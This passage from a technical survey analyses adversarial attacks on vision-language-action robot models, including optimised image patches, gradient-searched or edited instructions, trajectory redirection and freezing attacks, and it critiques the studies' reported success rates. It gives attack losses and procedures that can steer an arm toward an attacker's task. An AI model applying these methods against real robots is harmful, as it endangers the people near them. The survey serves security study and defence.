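Evidence for one of these three doesn't establish the others. For example, an arm can stray from the planned path and still pick up the knife. Several experiments on targeted attacks measure only whether the robot failed to deliver the carrot, which is none of the three.

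### The Targeted Manipulation Attack

Wang and colleagues made their targeted attack, the Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA), by changing only the loss in their patch optimisation. The attacker picks a bin $t_i$ for each attacked degree of freedom, and the patch has to make that bin probable on every recorded frame:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TMA}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{i \in I} \log p^i_{t_i}\Big]$$

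This is OpenVLA's cross-entropy training loss with the attacker's bin in place of the correct one. Its derivative with respect to a bin's score $s_b$ is $p_b - 1$ for the target bin and $p_b$ for every other bin, so gradient descent raises the target's score and lowers the rest. The derivative for the target is largest in magnitude when the target's probability is near zero, whereas UADA hardly changes the score of a bin that starts out improbable.

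TMA's loss also corresponds more closely to the robot's movement. When the loss for a degree of freedom is below 0.69, the target bin has a probability above 50%, so no other bin can be more likely and the model outputs exactly the chosen value. This holds only for a single frame, because the average loss over many frames can be low even if the patch fails on some of them.

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues set every target to 0, the middle of the range, which for position and rotation means little or no movement. The failure rates are averages over the four LIBERO suites, and the patches come from the same two sources as before.

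| Attacked degree of freedom | Failure rate, patch from LIBERO Long | Failure rate, patch from BridgeData |
|---|---|---|
| None (no patch) | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| None (random noise patch) | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| 1: x position | 99.5% | 68.7% |
| 2: y position | 99.8% | 84.2% |
| 3: z position | 99.3% | 51.0% |
| 4: x rotation | 67.6% | 58.6% |
| 5: y rotation | 98.2% | 68.8% |
| 6: z rotation | 93.2% | 51.2% |
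| 7: gripper | 87.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 to 3: all position axes | 100% | 86.6% |

With the LIBERO patches, attacking all three position axes made every rollout fail, while attacking the fourth degree of freedom, rotation about the x axis, made only 67.6% fail. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to redundancy, since grasping something like a bowl doesn't require that rotation.

Wang and colleagues' explanation fits the Object suite, where 37.4% of rollouts failed, much better than the Spatial suite, where 94.0% failed. Their explanation concerns bowl tasks, and every Spatial task is one, so most Spatial rollouts should have succeeded if the patch had only set the x rotation to 0. The loss does not constrain the other six outputs, so the patch probably disturbed them too.

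A failed rollout doesn't prove that the arm did what the attacker chose, because UADA and plain misclassification, which have quite different goals, also made nearly every rollout fail with patches from the same source.

### How close the outputs came to the target

In their supplement, Wang and colleagues measured the average distance between the model's output and the target for four nonzero targets on the x axis.

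| Target for x | Distance, patch from LIBERO Long | Failure rate | Distance, patch from BridgeData | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.072 | 82.5% | 0.055 | 62.5% |
| −0.5 | 0.049 | 87.8% | 0.071 | 68.8% |
| +1.0 | 0.132 | 78.4% | 0.103 | 63.8% |
| −1.0 | 0.107 | 74.2% | 0.121 | 58.3% |

Wang and colleagues give no distances for the model without a patch, but a baseline can be calculated if the distances are on the scale from −1 to +1. Any movement's distances to +1 and −1 add up to 2, so on a fixed set of frames the distances to these two targets average exactly 1 without an attack. With the patches, they average 0.12 (LIBERO) and 0.11 (BridgeData). For the targets +0.5 and −0.5, the average without an attack must be at least 0.5, and both sets of patches reduce it to about 0.06. TMA thus removed almost nine tenths of the distance. When Wang and colleagues varied the patch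 size from 3% to 10% of the picture, larger patches brought the movements even closer to the targets.

This is good evidence that an attacker can choose the action, but the same results could occur even if the outputs rarely hit the exact bin. A distance of 0.049 is about 6 bins, and 0.132 is about 17. Different patterns of error can also produce the same average. If the target is +1 and the correct movement is +0.3, a patch that works perfectly on 81% of frames and does nothing on the rest has the same average distance, 0.13, as a patch that is always 17 bins off.

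Judging by the failure rates, the patch didn't control the arm for whole rollouts. With a target of +1.0, the robot still finished its task in 21.6% of rollouts. An arm that moves as far as it can along x at every step would soon leave the table, so the patch can't have held the arm to its target throughout those rollouts. The failure rate is also lower for the extreme targets than for 0, although constant movement to one side should make the robot fail at least as often as no movement along that axis. One possible reason is that extreme movements are rarer in the training data and harder to elicit, which would fit with the larger distances.

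Wang and colleagues' only evidence that an attacker can make the arm follow a chosen path is plots of example rollouts, in which the arm's range of motion along the attacked axis shrinks. This shows some control over the path, but the attack aimed only to keep the arm from moving along that axis.

### Targeted attacks in the AttackVLA benchmark

Attacks from different teams are hard to compare because the teams use different models, simulators and definitions of success. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these attacks under one set of rules, using three open models and the four LIBERO suites. Besides OpenVLA, it used SpatialVLA, which adds three-dimensional position information and divides movements into adaptive bins, and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs compressed action tokens instead of using flow matching.

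The benchmark uses three measures of attack success. Untargeted success is the share of rollouts in which the user's task fails, static success is the share in which the arm stays still, and targeted success requires the arm to carry out the attacker's whole action sequence. The benchmark uses targeted success only for models trained on tampered data. It scores TMA by untargeted success, even though the attacker picks a target, so its results don't show how often TMA reached that target.

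| Attack | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | 100% | 39.5% | not tested |
| UPA | 94.2% | 43.6% | not tested |
| TMA | 100% | 54.7% | 24.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA is the most vulnerable of the three models and π0-FAST the most robust, and they attribute the difference to how the models encode movements as tokens. But the three models differ in many other ways, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of the encoding.

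The attacks may also have caused few of the failures reported for the two newer models. The paper's main results list no failure rates for the original models, but they do show that the retrained copies failed on normal inputs 39% to 43% of the time for SpatialVLA and 22% to 25% for π0-FAST. The failure rates under UADA and UPA on SpatialVLA, and under TMA on π0-FAST, are in the same ranges. Only TMA on SpatialVLA clearly exceeds its range. The comparison is rough because retraining may have made the copies worse than the originals.

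The same problem affects their trials on a real Franka arm, a common research robot with seven joints. They printed the TMA patch from the simulation, and π0-FAST failed 42.5% of the time with it in view. A retrained copy of the model failed 40% of its normal tasks on that arm. Li and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing another attack, that a failure may come from the attack or from the model's own limits.

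They say that little work has explored targeted attacks that produce a long, precise sequence of actions. They also doubt that test-time attacks suit this goal, because an attacker who doesn't change the weights can only elicit behaviour that the model already has. This turned out to be less limiting than it sounds, because a model that can pick up a carrot can often pick up a knife too.

### Natural-looking patches that repeat one action

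TMA patches look like colourful noise, so a person might remove one from a workbench. *Hidden in Plain Sight* introduces DURA, a method for making patches that look like ordinary pictures but still push the robot towards a chosen action, such as moving forward or not moving.

DURA uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. The procedure begins with a normal picture, converts it to the generator's compressed representation $z$ and adds noise until the picture is partly destroyed. The generator then restores it over 100 steps. At each step, DURA mixes in a little of the undisturbed restoration and shifts the result in the direction that lowers the attack loss:

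$$z_{t-1} = \text{Denoise}\big(0.8\, z_t + 0.2\, z_t^{\text{clean}}\big) - s\, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss towards the chosen action, averaged over many frames, and $s$ is the step size. Denoising pulls the patch towards images the generator is likely to produce, while the last term pulls it towards images that make the robot carry out the chosen action. An attacker without access to the weights estimates $g_t$ from 2,048 random variations per step, or 204,800 queries per patch. At OpenVLA's six control steps per second, that would take over nine hours even if each query used only one frame.

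The main results again use an attack success rate that counts failed rollouts. With access to the weights, DURA made OpenVLA and π0-FAST fail every time. Without access, it reached 86.0% on OpenVLA with patches optimised in simulation and 100% on π0-FAST. TMA reached 58.0% on π0-FAST here, more than twice the rate Li and colleagues found. The two teams may have optimised or placed the patch differently, so one paper's TMA result on a model doesn't reliably predict another's.

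DURA's developers also report a more useful measure, attack precision, which is the share of steps in a rollout that match the chosen action. These are their averages for OpenVLA:

| Condition | Steps that match the chosen action |
|---|---|
| No patch | 25.0% |
| DURA without access to the weights | 67.3% |
| DURA with access to the weights | 82.0% |

The chosen action in this measurement seems to be no movement, which an arm working normally apparently matches a quarter of the time, as the first row shows. In the other rows, DURA mostly produced the chosen action and kept producing it for most of the rollout. That is a stronger result than any Wang and colleagues measured for TMA. But the path is the simplest one possible, since the same action repeats at every step, and precision ranged from 61% to 99% across suites even with access to the weights.

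The precision results compare the optimised patch with no patch at all, so they don't prove the developers' claim that the optimised pattern, and not the mere presence of a patch, causes the freezing. An ordinary picture in the same place raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%, and to 67% on Long. Such a picture might also make the arm hesitate more often, though it is unlikely to account for most of the 57-point rise in precision.

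On a real Franka arm, DURA's developers placed the printed patch in the scene while the robot was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped, continued when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. This is convincing evidence that the patch caused the stops in that setting, but they give no success rate over repeated trials. They also measured how natural the patches look with six automatic image-quality scores, on which DURA came closer to the unpatched scene than TMA, UADA and UPA did. These scores don't measure whether people would overlook the patches.

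### Changing the reasoning before the movement

Some VLAs produce an intermediate result before they move, such as the name of the next subtask or a box around the object to grasp. This is called chain-of-thought reasoning, after the step-by-step text that language models write before an answer. Huang, Zhu and colleagues asked in *TRAP* (ICML 2026) whether an attacker could change the robot's movement by changing this intermediate result.

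Only one of the paper's three models, InstructVLA, reasons in words, by writing a subtask as text, although the title suggests written reasoning. GraspVLA predicts a box around the target object and a grasp position, and MolmoAct predicts depth information and a line through the image for the gripper to follow.

Before attacking the models, Huang and colleagues tested how much the movement depends on the reasoning. They gave each model the instruction for one object and the reasoning for another, such as "pick knife" with reasoning about an apple. GraspVLA picked up the object in the reasoning in 94.2% of rollouts, exactly its normal success rate, and never picked up the object in the instruction. In InstructVLA and MolmoAct, neither input dominated. Both models averaged about 0.05 on a score from −1 (the arm's path resembles the one for the instruction) to +1 (it resembles the one for the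 reasoning).

The attack, also called TRAP, optimises a patch with a loss that has two main parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j} \log P_\theta\big(r^{\star}_j \mid r^{\star}_{<j},\, x',\, \ell\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}$$

The first part of the loss makes the attacker's reasoning tokens $r^{\star}$ probable, given the patched image $x'$ and the user's real instruction $\ell$. The second brings the robot's movements close to those the attacker wants. To get the targets for both, Huang and colleagues ran the model without a patch on the attacker's instruction and recorded its reasoning and movements. They then trained the patch to reproduce these under the user's instruction. Each patch is trained for one pair of tasks, such as making the robot carry out "pick coke can" when the user asks for "pick orange".

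An attack counts as successful only if the simulator confirms that the robot completed the attacker's task. This avoids much of the problem with failure rates, because a robot almost never does the attacker's task by accident. Patches of random noise succeeded in 1.6% of rollouts on average. In one of the two simulators, the scenes also contained at least one additional object, so grabbing a wrong object was not enough to count as success.

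| Patch optimised for | MolmoAct (line through the image) | GraspVLA (box around the object) | InstructVLA (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 1.0% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Movements only | 9.7% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| Reasoning only | 49.5% | 69.0% | 4.0% |
| Both | 48.1% | 75.8% | 33.7% |
| Both, tested on new object layouts | 48.0% | 75.2% | 31.6% |

Huang and colleagues' patches made the robot carry out the attacker's chosen task in about half of all rollouts, and they worked almost as well when the objects were in new places. Against GraspVLA and MolmoAct, a patch aimed only at the model's reasoning worked about as well as one aimed at both its reasoning and its movements, while a patch aimed only at the movements rarely worked.

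InstructVLA, the only model here relevant to reasoning in text, behaved differently. The reasoning-only patch made it write the attacker's subtask, but the arm mostly repeated the same movement and completed the attacker's task no more often than with random noise. Huang and colleagues found that this patch pushed the model's internal representations far from their normal values, which may be why the movements broke down. The joint patch kept the representations closer to normal and reached a 33.7% success rate on the attacker's task.

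Written reasoning gives the attacker another target, but in this model changing the text wasn't enough to control the arm. A sentence such as "pick up the apple" in the model's output is therefore weak evidence of what the arm will do. This result comes from one model and may not hold for text reasoning in general. Huang and colleagues also didn't compare a model with and without its reasoning, so their results don't show that reasoning makes a VLA easier to attack.

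Text helps the defender because a program can compare it with the user's instruction. Huang and colleagues did this with a small text encoder that checks whether the two mean the same thing. For InstructVLA, it rejected 91.9% of attacked cases and accepted 86.1% of normal ones, a false alarm in about one normal case in seven. An attacker who altered the movements but not the text should pass this check, although on InstructVLA a patch of that kind succeeded in only 6.8% of rollouts.

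The attacker's control is fragile in other ways too. On the task where the attack worked best, rewording the instruction cut its success rate from 67.4% to 25.1% on InstructVLA but hardly changed it on MolmoAct (72.0% to 70.6%). Covering the middle tenth of the patch reduced success to 20.0% on InstructVLA, 2.8% on MolmoAct and zero on GraspVLA. When Huang and colleagues trained one patch to produce the same behaviour under several instructions about objects in the scene, it worked in at most 25.0% of rollouts.

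In their trials on a real arm, the attack altered the model's reasoning more often than it made the robot carry out the attacker's task. The user asked GraspVLA to pick up a carrot, and the attacker wanted it to pick up a knife. With a printed patch on the table, the reasoning went wrong for at least one step in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot picked up the knife in only 5. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to scenes that changed too much as the arm moved and to GraspVLA's tendency to draw its box around the patch. A larger patch, used as a tablecloth with objects standing on it, succeeded in 19 of 50 trials.

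### Updating the target during the rollout

Reasoning is a useful target in some models, but an attacker can redirect a whole task in others by matching movements alone, despite what the results for InstructVLA and GraspVLA might suggest. Ye and colleagues optimised patches against five other models in LIBERO to match recorded movements for the attacker's task, with no reasoning in the loss. On average, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46.6% of rollouts with a patch and in 46.9% with a perturbation of the whole picture, bounded at 8/255. Random noise almost never achieved this.

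Their own method, TRACO, deals with the mismatch between recorded movements and the places where the arm ends up under attack. It alternates between running the robot and optimising the perturbation:

1. The robot runs with the user's instruction and the current perturbation, and the attacker records the pictures along the way, without the perturbation.
2. At selected pictures, the attacker gives the same model the other instruction and notes what it would do from there. These answers become the new targets.
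3. The attacker updates the perturbation so that the model gives those answers under the user's instruction, and then runs the robot again.

The choice of pictures in the second step matters a great deal. TRACO compares the gripper's position with a successful run of the attacker's task and finds the last checkpoint up to which the two stay within 4 centimetres of each other (8 in a second simulator). It puts one group of targets at that point, where progress stalls, and another at the checkpoints before it, so that an update doesn't undo what already works. If $\ell_F$ and $\ell_P$ are the average errors of the two groups, the loss is

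$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ell_F^2 + \ell_P^2\big)$$

Its gradient is $\ell_F \nabla \ell_F + \ell_P \nabla \ell_P$, so whichever group has the larger error gets more weight.

| Perturbation | Matching recorded movements | TRACO | TRACO, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, whole picture | 46.9% | 85.2% | 75.9% |
| Patch, 3.5% of the picture | 46.6% | 53.5% | 50.6% |

These percentages are shares of rollouts in which the robot completed the attacker's task. Tests on one of the models with a bounded perturbation show where the gain comes from. Fixed targets gave 43.6%, targets refreshed at randomly chosen pictures gave 58.4%, and the full method gave 89.2%. The gain for patches is much smaller, and on one model, which predicts movements by regression, TRACO did slightly worse than plain matching (19.2% against 23.6%). The highest success rates therefore require the less realistic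 attacker, who can alter the camera's digital output.

In the physical test, the instruction was to pick up a toy bee, but the attacker wanted the arm to pick up a watch. With a printed TRACO patch, the arm picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 with plain matching. The difference could easily be due to chance, but both results show that a printed patch can redirect a real arm to another task. Without a patch, the model picked up the watch in 93.3% of trials when instructed to, so the attacker's chosen task was one it already did well.

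Ye and colleagues acknowledge that TRACO depends on this ability, because the model supplies its own targets and may give poor ones from positions where it struggles. The attacker must also run the robot or a simulator repeatedly, about 50 times per pair of tasks in LIBERO. TRACO still took less time than plain matching, at 89 minutes against 396 on one model, because it needed far fewer updates. The same kind of feedback also works for attacks on the prompt. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes prompts that still appear to ask for the user's task but lead the robot to complete another one.

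## Altering the instruction instead of the image

An attacker can also change the instruction instead of the image. Gradients are as easy to compute for the words as for the pixels, but they are harder to use because a word, unlike a pixel, can't change by a small amount.

### Why the gradient only suggests replacements

Inside the network, each token is a vector called an embedding. The gradient shows how the loss would change if that vector moved a little, but the attacker needs to know what happens when it jumps to the embedding of another token. If $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the embedding at position $i$ and $\mathbf{e}_c$ that of a candidate replacement, the gradient gives only an estimate:

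$$\mathcal{L}(c) - \mathcal{L}(i) \approx (\mathbf{e}_c - \mathbf{e}_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}$$

After one backward pass, this estimate takes little compute for all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. But it relies on the slope staying the same between the current token and the candidate. Token embeddings are usually far apart, and the loss can rise and fall many times between them, so a candidate with a high estimate may have no effect.

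Attackers therefore use the estimates to shortlist replacements, then run the model on each one to measure the real loss. An instruction of ten tokens has about 320,000 possible single-token replacements, and testing them all on one image would take almost 15 hours at OpenVLA's six control steps per second. The best-known method of this type, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), was developed to attack chatbots. It keeps the best replacement it has tested and repeats the search from there. It can miss two changes that work only together, so a failed search doesn't prove that no harmful wording exists.

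### One change for the whole rollout

A VLA receives the same instruction with every new image, so an attacker who alters it once, before the task starts, alters the input to every later step. A printed patch has to work from changing angles and in changing light, while altered text reaches the model as the same tokens each time. The text's effect on the robot's movement can still vary because the images change. Jones and colleagues showed in 2025 that a short optimised suffix on the instruction can make OpenVLA output chosen actions and keep doing so over many steps, according to *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* and *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

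The altered text doesn't have to mention anything harmful. Attacks on chatbots usually have to get past the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but VLAs normally have no such training. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that developers pair every instruction in the training data with a demonstrated movement, so the data contain no case where the right response is to stay still.

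Jang and colleagues gave an empty instruction to six models fine-tuned on LIBERO, and the arm started moving in every episode. Five of the six went on to complete one of the scene's tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. Telling the models not to move unless they had a task stopped none of them. The danger is the movement itself, so a filter that checks instructions for dangerous words would not detect it.

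### What the gradient adds in VLA-Fool

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) attacks a fine-tuned OpenVLA with a collection of methods called VLA-Fool. For text, it uses GCG and a version that picks the most influential word by its gradient and tests only one of four kinds of replacement: a vaguer name for an object, a changed attribute such as colour or size, a looser description of position or quantity, or a negation or comparison. It also tests three additions that need no gradient. The table gives failure rates.

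| Change to the instruction | Gradient | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | yes | 73.8% | 80.0% | 88.1% | 75.0% | 79.2% |
| Vaguer object name | yes | 50.0% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 75.0% | 74.1% |
| Changed attribute | yes | 33.3% | 83.3% | 54.8% | 54.2% | 56.4% |
| Looser position or quantity | yes | 40.5% | 43.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% | 39.9% |
| Negation or comparison | yes | 36.7% | 46.7% | 45.2% | 75.0% | 52.3% |
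| Suffix that overrides the instruction | no | 69.0% | 53.3% | 88.1% | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Suffix of random code | no | 69.0% | 76.7% | 100% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Misleading prefix | no | 23.8% | 63.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 40.5% |

The suffix of random code did slightly better than the full gradient search (GCG), and the other suffix was only 8 points behind GCG. These differences could be due to chance. Yan and colleagues describe five trials per task, which would be 50 per suite, but a rate of 73.8% can't come from 50 rollouts. The percentages fit 42 rollouts each for Spatial and Goal, 30 for Object and 24 for Long. On those counts, GCG caused 110 failures in 138 rollouts, the random-code suffix caused 114 and the other suffix caused 100.

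They give no failure rate without an attack, but their other results put a rough upper limit on it. The mildest perturbation in each suite, including those that only add noise to the image, produced failure rates of 14%, 43%, 19% and 33%. Unless these perturbations helped the robot, the unattacked model failed in at most about 27% of rollouts on average, close to the 23.5% that Kim and colleagues list. GCG therefore raised the failure rate by at least about 50 percentage points.

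Yan and colleagues didn't test a similar number of random word changes, so it is unclear how much of this effect comes from the gradient. The closest comparison is *LIBERO-Plus*, in which Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote the instructions in richer and more complex language without optimising them against any model. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 26.8%, a failure rate of 73.2%. The two test set-ups differ, but if ordinary rewording does almost as much damage as GCG, the gradient adds little to an attack that only aims at failure. The gradient probably matters more when the attacker wants a particular movement, since random text is unlikely to produce one chosen value out of 256, but VLA-Fool doesn't test this.

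The four restricted searches can also change what the user is asking for, for example by substituting a different colour or adding a negation, although Yan and colleagues credit them with preserving the instruction's logical structure and coherence. A robot that then doesn't do the original task may have understood the new instruction correctly. A vague object name can leave out information that a person would also need. The looser descriptions of position and quantity stay closest to the original meaning, and they also did the least damage. On the Spatial suite, Yan and colleagues found that failures increased as the altered instructions became less similar to the originals.

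### VLA-Fool's image and combined attacks

VLA-Fool also includes attacks on the image. Yan and colleagues optimised patches to push the movement as far as possible from the correct one, measured by squared distance. A patch made to look like a small object in the scene caused an average failure rate of 75.4%, and one attached to the robot's arm caused 100% in every suite. The arm patch moves with the gripper and may hide it, so without a test of a blank patch in the same place, it is unclear how much the pattern contributed. Noise that turned scattered pixels black or white caused 84.9% failures without using gradients, more than the object patch. Other kinds of noise caused about 50%.

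The third group of attacks alters image and text together. If $\mathbf{p}_i$ are the vectors for the image squares and $\mathbf{w}_j$ those for the words, and a prime marks the altered versions, the attacker maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mis}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{w}_j) - \cos(\mathbf{p}'_i,\mathbf{w}'_j)\big|$$

where $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of squares and words. The loss is high when words no longer match the same parts of the picture as before, and it contains no term for the movement. Average failure rates were between 95.6% and 100%.

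Yan and colleagues conclude that breaking this match is "sufficient and necessary" to make the robot fail. It may be sufficient, but it can't be necessary, because OpenVLA fails in roughly a quarter of rollouts with nothing altered. They pair each suite with the other three but don't explain how they formed the pairs. If they combined one suite's instructions with another's scenes, the task would often have been impossible.

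### Small edits without gradients

In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to edit instructions. They rewarded it when a robot that succeeded with the original instruction failed with the edited one, and reduced the reward for large edits. The training used only the results of rollouts, not the VLA's gradients. They trained the model against π0.5, then tested it on new tasks with π0.5 and five other models, which did not include OpenVLA. The table shows average success rates for the six models.

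| Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6% | 97.8% | 100% | 82.2% | 93.9% |
| Edited | 86.7% | 88.9% | 51.1% | 66.7% | 73.3% |

The edits changed 13 characters on average. Each model had only 15 rollouts per suite, so the drops on Spatial and Object are each just 8 rollouts out of 90. The drop on Goal is far too large to be due to chance.

In some of the failures on Goal, however, the robot may have followed the altered instruction correctly. The penalty for large edits counts characters, not changes in meaning, and 13 characters are enough to name a different object. The altered instruction may therefore describe another task the robot can do, and a robot that does that task still counts as having failed. Wu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

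They also trained separate editors to make the robot take longer and to make it break constraints, for example by colliding with something or using too much force. Violations rose by a third on average, again mostly on Goal, where they increased 2.6-fold. On Spatial and Object they stayed about the same.

Training the editor made its attacks only slightly more damaging. GPT-5 mini, with the same editing tools but no training for the task, lowered π0.5's success by 14.5 points, compared with 16.7 for the trained editor. GPT-5 mini needed more than twice as many character edits, averaged over the three aims.

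### How much the models use the instruction

The concentration on Goal is probably because all ten Goal tasks share one scene, so only the instruction tells the model which task to do. In most of the other LIBERO tasks, the model can identify the task from the scene, because it saw that layout with only one task in training.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction to ask for a different object that was also in the scene and within reach. On the Object suite, four recent models still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. π0.5 was the most responsive, but completed the new task in only 11.5% of trials. In six real scenes, it picked up the original object in 74.2% of trials and the requested one in 5.8%.

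They also replaced the nouns or the whole instruction with unrelated text. The table lists the resulting success rates on the original task, along with those that *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports for π0 when every task has the same generic command.

| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Original | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
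| π0.5 | Random nouns | 99.0% | 96.6% | 81.5% | 94.2% |
| π0.5 | Random sentence | 66.4% | 64.9% | 11.7% | 78.6% |
| π0 | Same generic command for all tasks | 29.2% | 43.4% | 2.2% | 30.2% |

Random nouns in the instruction barely lower π0.5's success rate outside the Goal suite. But a random sentence lowers its success on the Object suite by about a third, although the original instruction had little effect on which object it picked up. The text evidently affects how well the model moves even where it has little effect on what the model does. Jiang and colleagues could identify the requested object from the model's internal activations with a simple classifier, so the model encodes the new request but rarely acts on it.

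Other measurements also suggest that the instruction often has little effect on what these models do. Fei and colleagues removed it, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on Object. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, replaced it with meaningless letters, and the robot moved in nearly the same way. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of rollouts on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, against 47.8% for one trained with them. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) found that instructions about how to carry out a task generally didn't improve success, and suggests that language may mainly tell the model which task it is in.

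These models do respond to language, though. According to Jang and colleagues, Xie and Alanwar found that OpenVLA-OFT completed a swapped task in 97% of episodes on Goal. The original OpenVLA is much more sensitive to wording than OpenVLA-OFT, its successor, and the same rewording cut their success by 50 and 16 points respectively. Zhou and colleagues also report severe sensitivity to paraphrase, along with the indifference to meaningless letters.

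This means that text attacks can cause failures in different ways. The altered words may make the model do what they now ask for, which seems most likely on Goal. They may leave it without a usable request, so that it tends to fall back on a familiar task. Or they may just disturb the movement, as random sentences do. A failure rate combines all three. It also follows that an attacker can't expect to make π0.5 take a different object in an Object scene by naming that object, even though this would be the simplest text attack.

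### Redirecting a task with a few characters

The attack in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* aims to make the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's. The attacker changes only the instruction, once, before the rollout. The altered instruction must stay readable, differ from the original by a few characters, still look like the user's request, and contain no words from the attacker's task. The attack succeeds if the rollout ends with the attacker's task done and the user's task not done.

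The team reports success rates of 91.8% on OpenVLA, 93.9% on OpenVLA-OFT and 97.5% on π0.5, and above 90% on seven of nine models. The edits averaged 3.4 characters. These rates cover only cases in which the model could do both the user's task and the attacker's when asked plainly. OpenVLA completed the user's task in 76.5% of cases and the attacker's in 69.4%, so the attack would succeed in at most about 64% of all cases.

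A change of a few characters that looks small to a person may be large to the model, because the tokenizer can split a misspelled word into several unfamiliar tokens. In π0.5, replacing the internal values for the misspelled destination word with those from the correct spelling made the movement stop resembling the attacker's task. Doing the same for other words had little effect. Running a spell checker on the instruction cut the attack's success on Goal from 95.1% to 31.8%, which also suggests that much of the effect comes from the spelling.

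The paper also gives a bound on how far the robot can end up from where the attacker wants it. Let $\epsilon_k$ be the difference, at step $k$, between the movement under the altered instruction and the movement of a controller that does the attacker's task. After $K$ steps, the distance between the two final states is at most

$$c\,\big(\epsilon_{K-1} + \alpha\,\epsilon_{K-2} + \alpha^2\,\epsilon_{K-3} + \dots + \alpha^{K-1}\,\epsilon_0\big)$$

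where $c$ measures how strongly a movement affects the next state and $\alpha$ how much a difference between states can grow in one step. With $\alpha = 1.1$ and 20 steps, an error at the first step counts about six times as much as the same error at the last. The bound assumes that small differences have limited effects, which is a weak assumption when a gripper closes, because a few millimetres can decide whether it holds the bowl. So the mathematics explains why early steps matter but doesn't guarantee success in practice.

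The high success rates are hard to take at face value because the team searched for a separate wording for each fixed starting position and tested it from that same position. For models that generate movements from random noise, they also fixed the random seed. The rates therefore measure how often a search can find a wording that works once, not how often that wording would work again if the bowl were slightly further left. Trials on a small real arm partly address this, since the altered instructions also made three models' success at the original task collapse there.

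The redirection team's results also conflict with other measurements of instruction following. The team reports that π0.5 did the attacker's task in 96.8% of cases on the Object suite when asked for it plainly, but Jiang and colleagues got 11.5% when they asked the same model for another object there. For OpenVLA-OFT, the team reports 97.2%, while Fei and colleagues found that success fell almost to zero in a similar test. The teams may have chosen different kinds of alternative task, but that would have to explain a gap of more than 80 points.

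The reported success rates without an attack don't help settle it. For OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, they match those Kim and colleagues list to the decimal in all four suites, and for π0.5 they match Kim and colleagues' figures for π0, a different model. The team probably took them from earlier papers. Their results on Goal are easier to believe, because that is the suite where other researchers have also found that changing the words changes the task.

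## Making the robot stop moving

When Jang and colleagues told six VLAs not to move, none of them stopped. A small change to the camera image seems to work better than instructions. In a freezing attack, the attacker alters the image so that the model outputs "no action" whatever the user asks for.

*FreezeVLA* (Xin Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) was among the first studies of attacks that make the robot stop moving. The attacker has white-box access to the model but can't see or change the user's instruction, so the adversarial image has to work with instructions it was never optimised for.

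### Freezing, wrong movements and delays

Freezing also differs from setting one axis to zero, as TMA did, which leaves the arm able to move along the others. Because a frozen arm does nothing, the attack looks mild by the usual measures. If the correct movement is +0.30 on OpenVLA's scale and the model outputs 0, the normalised action discrepancy is 0.30/1.30, or 23%. If the correct movement is +0.02, it is 2%. The task still fails if the arm stays frozen. Xin Wang and colleagues add that people could mistake a still robot for one on standby or finished with its task, and that safety monitors could miss it too, though they didn't test any monitor.

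A robot can also stand still because its model takes too long to compute an action. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that make a model compute for longer, so that it answers late or uses more energy. One of them used altered images to make the answers of vision-language models about eight times longer by delaying the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a model's output. FreezeVLA instead makes this token come early in two of the three models that Xin Wang and colleagues attacked, which should shorten the computation. Gu and colleagues therefore don't count it as a latency attack.

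A semantic denial-of-service attack feeds a robot a few words that sound like a safety warning, and the language model controlling the robot stops it as a precaution (*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, 2026). Gu and colleagues report that such phrases caused a complete stop in up to 98.3% of cases, in tests with a simulated controller and no physical robot. The attack can also have less visible effects, such as making the robot call a person for no reason or getting it stuck in a loop of acknowledging and waiting. It relies on a model that has learned to stop when it detects possible danger, which VLAs are not normally trained to do.

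*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) classifies both freezing and triggered halts as a loss of availability, because a robot that is out of service at a critical moment can do as much harm as one that moves wrongly. Stopping is usually safe when an arm is over an empty table, but not when it is holding a pan over a flame.

### Which output counts as "freeze"

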